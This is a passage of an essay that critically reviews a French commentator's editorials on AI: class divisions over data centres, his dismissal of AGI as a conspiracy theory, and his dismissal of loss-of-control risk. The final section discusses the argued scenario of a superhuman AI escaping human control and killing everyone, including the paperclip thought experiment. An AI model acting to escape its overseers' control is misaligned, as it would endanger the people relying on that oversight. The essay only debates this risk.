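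For the United States, Guillaud relies on other people, such as the activist Saul Levin, who told the journalist Andrew Cockburn in *Harper's Magazine* that the conflict over data centres was one of class. Guillaud supports this with a Gallup survey of 13 May 2026, which found that opposition to data centres does not vary significantly with age, ethnic origin, education, income or how urban an area is. His next sentence is a quotation about the top against the bottom. It appears to be Levin's, but readers could easily take it for Gallup's conclusion because it follows the survey.

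Gallup's finding counts against the class argument as Guillaud first states it. If high earners and graduates favoured AI and everyone else opposed it, and if attitudes to data centres reflected attitudes to AI, opposition to data centres should fall as income and education rise. Gallup found no significant difference. The second assumption may be wrong, since Gallup asked about data centres in people's own area, and a well-paid lawyer may use a chatbot all day and still not want a data centre nearby. But then the survey is little guide to support for AI in general, and Guillaud can't use it as evidence for his side either.

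"Top against bottom" could instead refer to power. The top would be the people who decide to build a data centre or impose a tool, and the bottom everybody who has to live with the decision, including some who earn well. Very few people make such decisions, so a national survey could show equal opposition at every income level even if nearly all the decision-makers were in favour. This reading fits an American poll that Guillaud mentions, which *Futurism* summed up as showing that AI chief executives are even less popular than their data centres. It also fits Guillaud's own complaint that AI is now added to every digital tool without giving users a choice.

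This version is more plausible, but it differs from the one in his opening paragraph. The highest occupational categories in France include many engineers, teachers and salaried managers who make no decisions about AI. One of his sources, an article by Jules Thomas in *Le Monde*, is about *cadres* (managers and professionals) who struggle with orders to use AI and in some cases refuse. Horwath's unhappy colleagues, whom Guillaud had written about a week earlier, are also well-paid graduates. In these cases, the divide is between people who give the order to use AI and people who receive it, often within the same occupation.

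For a French comparison, Prévost (2026) writes in *Tout le monde déteste l'algorithme* that protest against AI and data centres has become mainstream in both the West and the global South, and urges the left to take it up before the presidential election. A movement with such broad support could well set many people against the few who make the decisions, but it would be odd if its supporters came only from the lower occupational groups.

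A better test would compare people on similar pay, some of whom decide whether their workplace adopts AI while others must use whatever they are given. It could look for what Guillaud observes in offices, where employees complain of managers who use AI to flood them with absurd instructions, pointless tasks and constant changes of direction. He argues that the boss's AI confirms what the boss already wants to believe. A manager who asks a chatbot to assess a plan may get a fluent defence of it, and an employee who disagrees, even one on nearly the same salary, then has to counter that defence as well as the manager's own arguments.

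### Artificial general intelligence

Guillaud's editorial of 18 November 2025 is harsher. Its subtitle calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) the tech industry's conspiracist delusion. AGI roughly means AI that can match or exceed people in all kinds of intellectual work. Most of the argument comes from *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) that *MIT Technology Review* had published less than three weeks earlier.

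Heaven lists three ingredients of a conspiracy theory: a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a better future that depends on believers uncovering hidden truths, and the hope of rescue from the horrors of this world. He finds nearly all of them in AGI, though he concedes that it is not exactly a conspiracy theory. Guillaud reports this concession but leaves it out of his subtitle.

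Part of the case is historical. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg started using the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) when the idea of a machine equal to people was hardly taken seriously. Goertzel made it the title of a book in 2006 and organised a conference in 2008, which became annual. Legg took the term to DeepMind, the AI laboratory he co-founded. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then gave respectability to the fears of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AGI to be a catastrophe. This history explains how a fringe idea spread, but many sound ideas have spread from the fringe in the same way.

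The stronger part of the argument is that AGI has no precise, shared definition, so nobody can refute it, and its believers can push back the predicted date without consequence. Guillaud also quotes the journalist Adam Becker, who objects to treating intelligence as a single measurable quantity that grows with resources and computing power. As Guillaud presents them, neither Heaven nor Becker identifies a particular task that AI will never do.

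A year later, the complaint about definitions is still partly valid. On 25 November 2026, according to Digg, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%. The qualifier "minimal" suggests that "AGI" covers several things. But the forecast's date is close enough for people to hold Legg to it.

The description of AGI as a delusion has become hard to defend. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and language models can now control robots. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This doesn't settle whether intelligence is one quantity, but more general and more capable machines now exist, and researchers can measure their progress on tasks without agreeing on what AGI means. Guillaud's own site reflects the change. In September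 2026 he wrote, in the review of Kaplan, that the performance of these systems is only a question of power, volume and money, a view quite close to the one he had mocked through Becker. In October he relayed Horwath's account of agents producing entire company strategies without disputing it.

His other criticisms don't depend on AI being weak. A barber who sells a recording of his skill has more to lose if the robot works. If a manager can replace a department with agents, it becomes more urgent to ask who gave the manager that power. The AGI editorial mixes the two kinds of objection, since it also presents superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as being most like an unrestrained capitalism promoted by neoreactionaries. That is a judgement about the politics of the people who want to build it, who could hold those views and still succeed.

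### Losing control of advanced AI

Guillaud discusses humans losing control of advanced AI only in asides in the same editorial, all of them dismissive. He calls Yudkowsky's concepts specious. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI would kill everyone, and call for a total ban on building one. Guillaud writes that Yudkowsky piles up extravagant statements, and that the book became a bestseller despite its "vacuité" (emptiness). A section heading describes the paperclip scenario, a thought experiment about a machine that destroys everything to make more paperclips, as a fantasy.

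He draws his reasons from Becker, who finds the book rambling and superficial, and from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang observed that the imagined superintelligence does what every tech start-up dreams of doing, which is to grow exponentially and eliminate competitors until it has a complete monopoly. Becker similarly sees the feared apocalypse as a distorted, science-fiction version of our own world.

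This may explain why people in Silicon Valley find the scenario easy to imagine, but it doesn't show that the scenario is wrong. Guillaud has argued for years that companies pursue growth at other people's expense and escape the control of those they affect. If he is right, a far more capable machine built by such companies is a reason for more concern. Heaven says that AI companies sell AGI relentlessly, but Guillaud can't explain the fear as salesmanship in this case, because Yudkowsky and Soares want to forbid the product.

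Guillaud's objection to the ban is also hard to reconcile with the interest in prohibition he had expressed to Berthier, and with his call in the Souveraine Tech interview for proof of harmlessness before release. He could reject every prediction in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and still demand that proof for advanced AI, which would put the burden of proof on developers to show that they can keep control of their systems.
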